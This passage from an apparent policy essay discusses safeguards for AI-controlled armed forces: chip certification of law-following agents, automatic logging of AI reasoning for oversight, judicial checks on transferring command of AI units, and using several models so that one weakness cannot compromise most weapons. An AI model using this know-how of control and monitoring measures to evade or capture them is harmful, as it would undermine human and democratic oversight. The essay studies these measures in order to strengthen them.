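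A hardware requirement could make neglect harder. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that engineers might design chips to run only AI agents that a public or private body has certified as law-following, and that Congress could require the government to run its agents only on those chips. If the certificates expired every year, neglecting the rules would ground the force, and Congress would notice. But a missed deadline could also disarm the country, so lawmakers would want an emergency exception, which presidents would be tempted to use. Automatic records are a less drastic safeguard. AI systems can log what they do and often write out their reasoning, so other systems could search those logs and report suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee.

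Putting governors in command would also risk another Little Rock, where the Arkansas Guard obeyed Governor Orval Faubus in defying a court order. Faubus needed guardsmen who were willing to obey him, but a governor with obedient machines would not. Common model rules would bind governors too, because units that refuse to defy a court order would refuse a governor as readily as a president.

If the rules failed, taking a governor's units away might only require changing whose orders the machines accept. But a president with this power could take every governor's units in an afternoon. To guard against this, Congress could require a judge's certificate before any transfer, as it did in 1792 for some militia calls.

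The best argument for leaving the force undivided is the threat from foreign enemies. James Madison doubted that power over the militia could be split between two authorities, and a rival state with a fast, unified AI army would be a good reason to agree with him. In its policy list, Forethought accepts that safeguards may slow the adoption of AI and that protecting democracy "only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a government may feel it has little choice but to use AI agents if its competitors do.

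One answer is to divide control only over operations at home and keep a single command for war abroad. The Constitution did roughly that with the militia and the army, until Congress made guardsmen members of both. Machines that fight abroad can likewise be used at home, so a domestic restriction on AI units would need to cover any machine that could operate there, whatever its official purpose.

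Some of the division would also help in a war. If most autonomous weapons share the same software, an enemy who finds one weakness may be able to disable or capture most of them. Separate models make that harder, for the same reason they make a coup harder. Even generals who have no interest in restraining their own government might therefore want several suppliers, though the extra models would cost more and be harder to run together.
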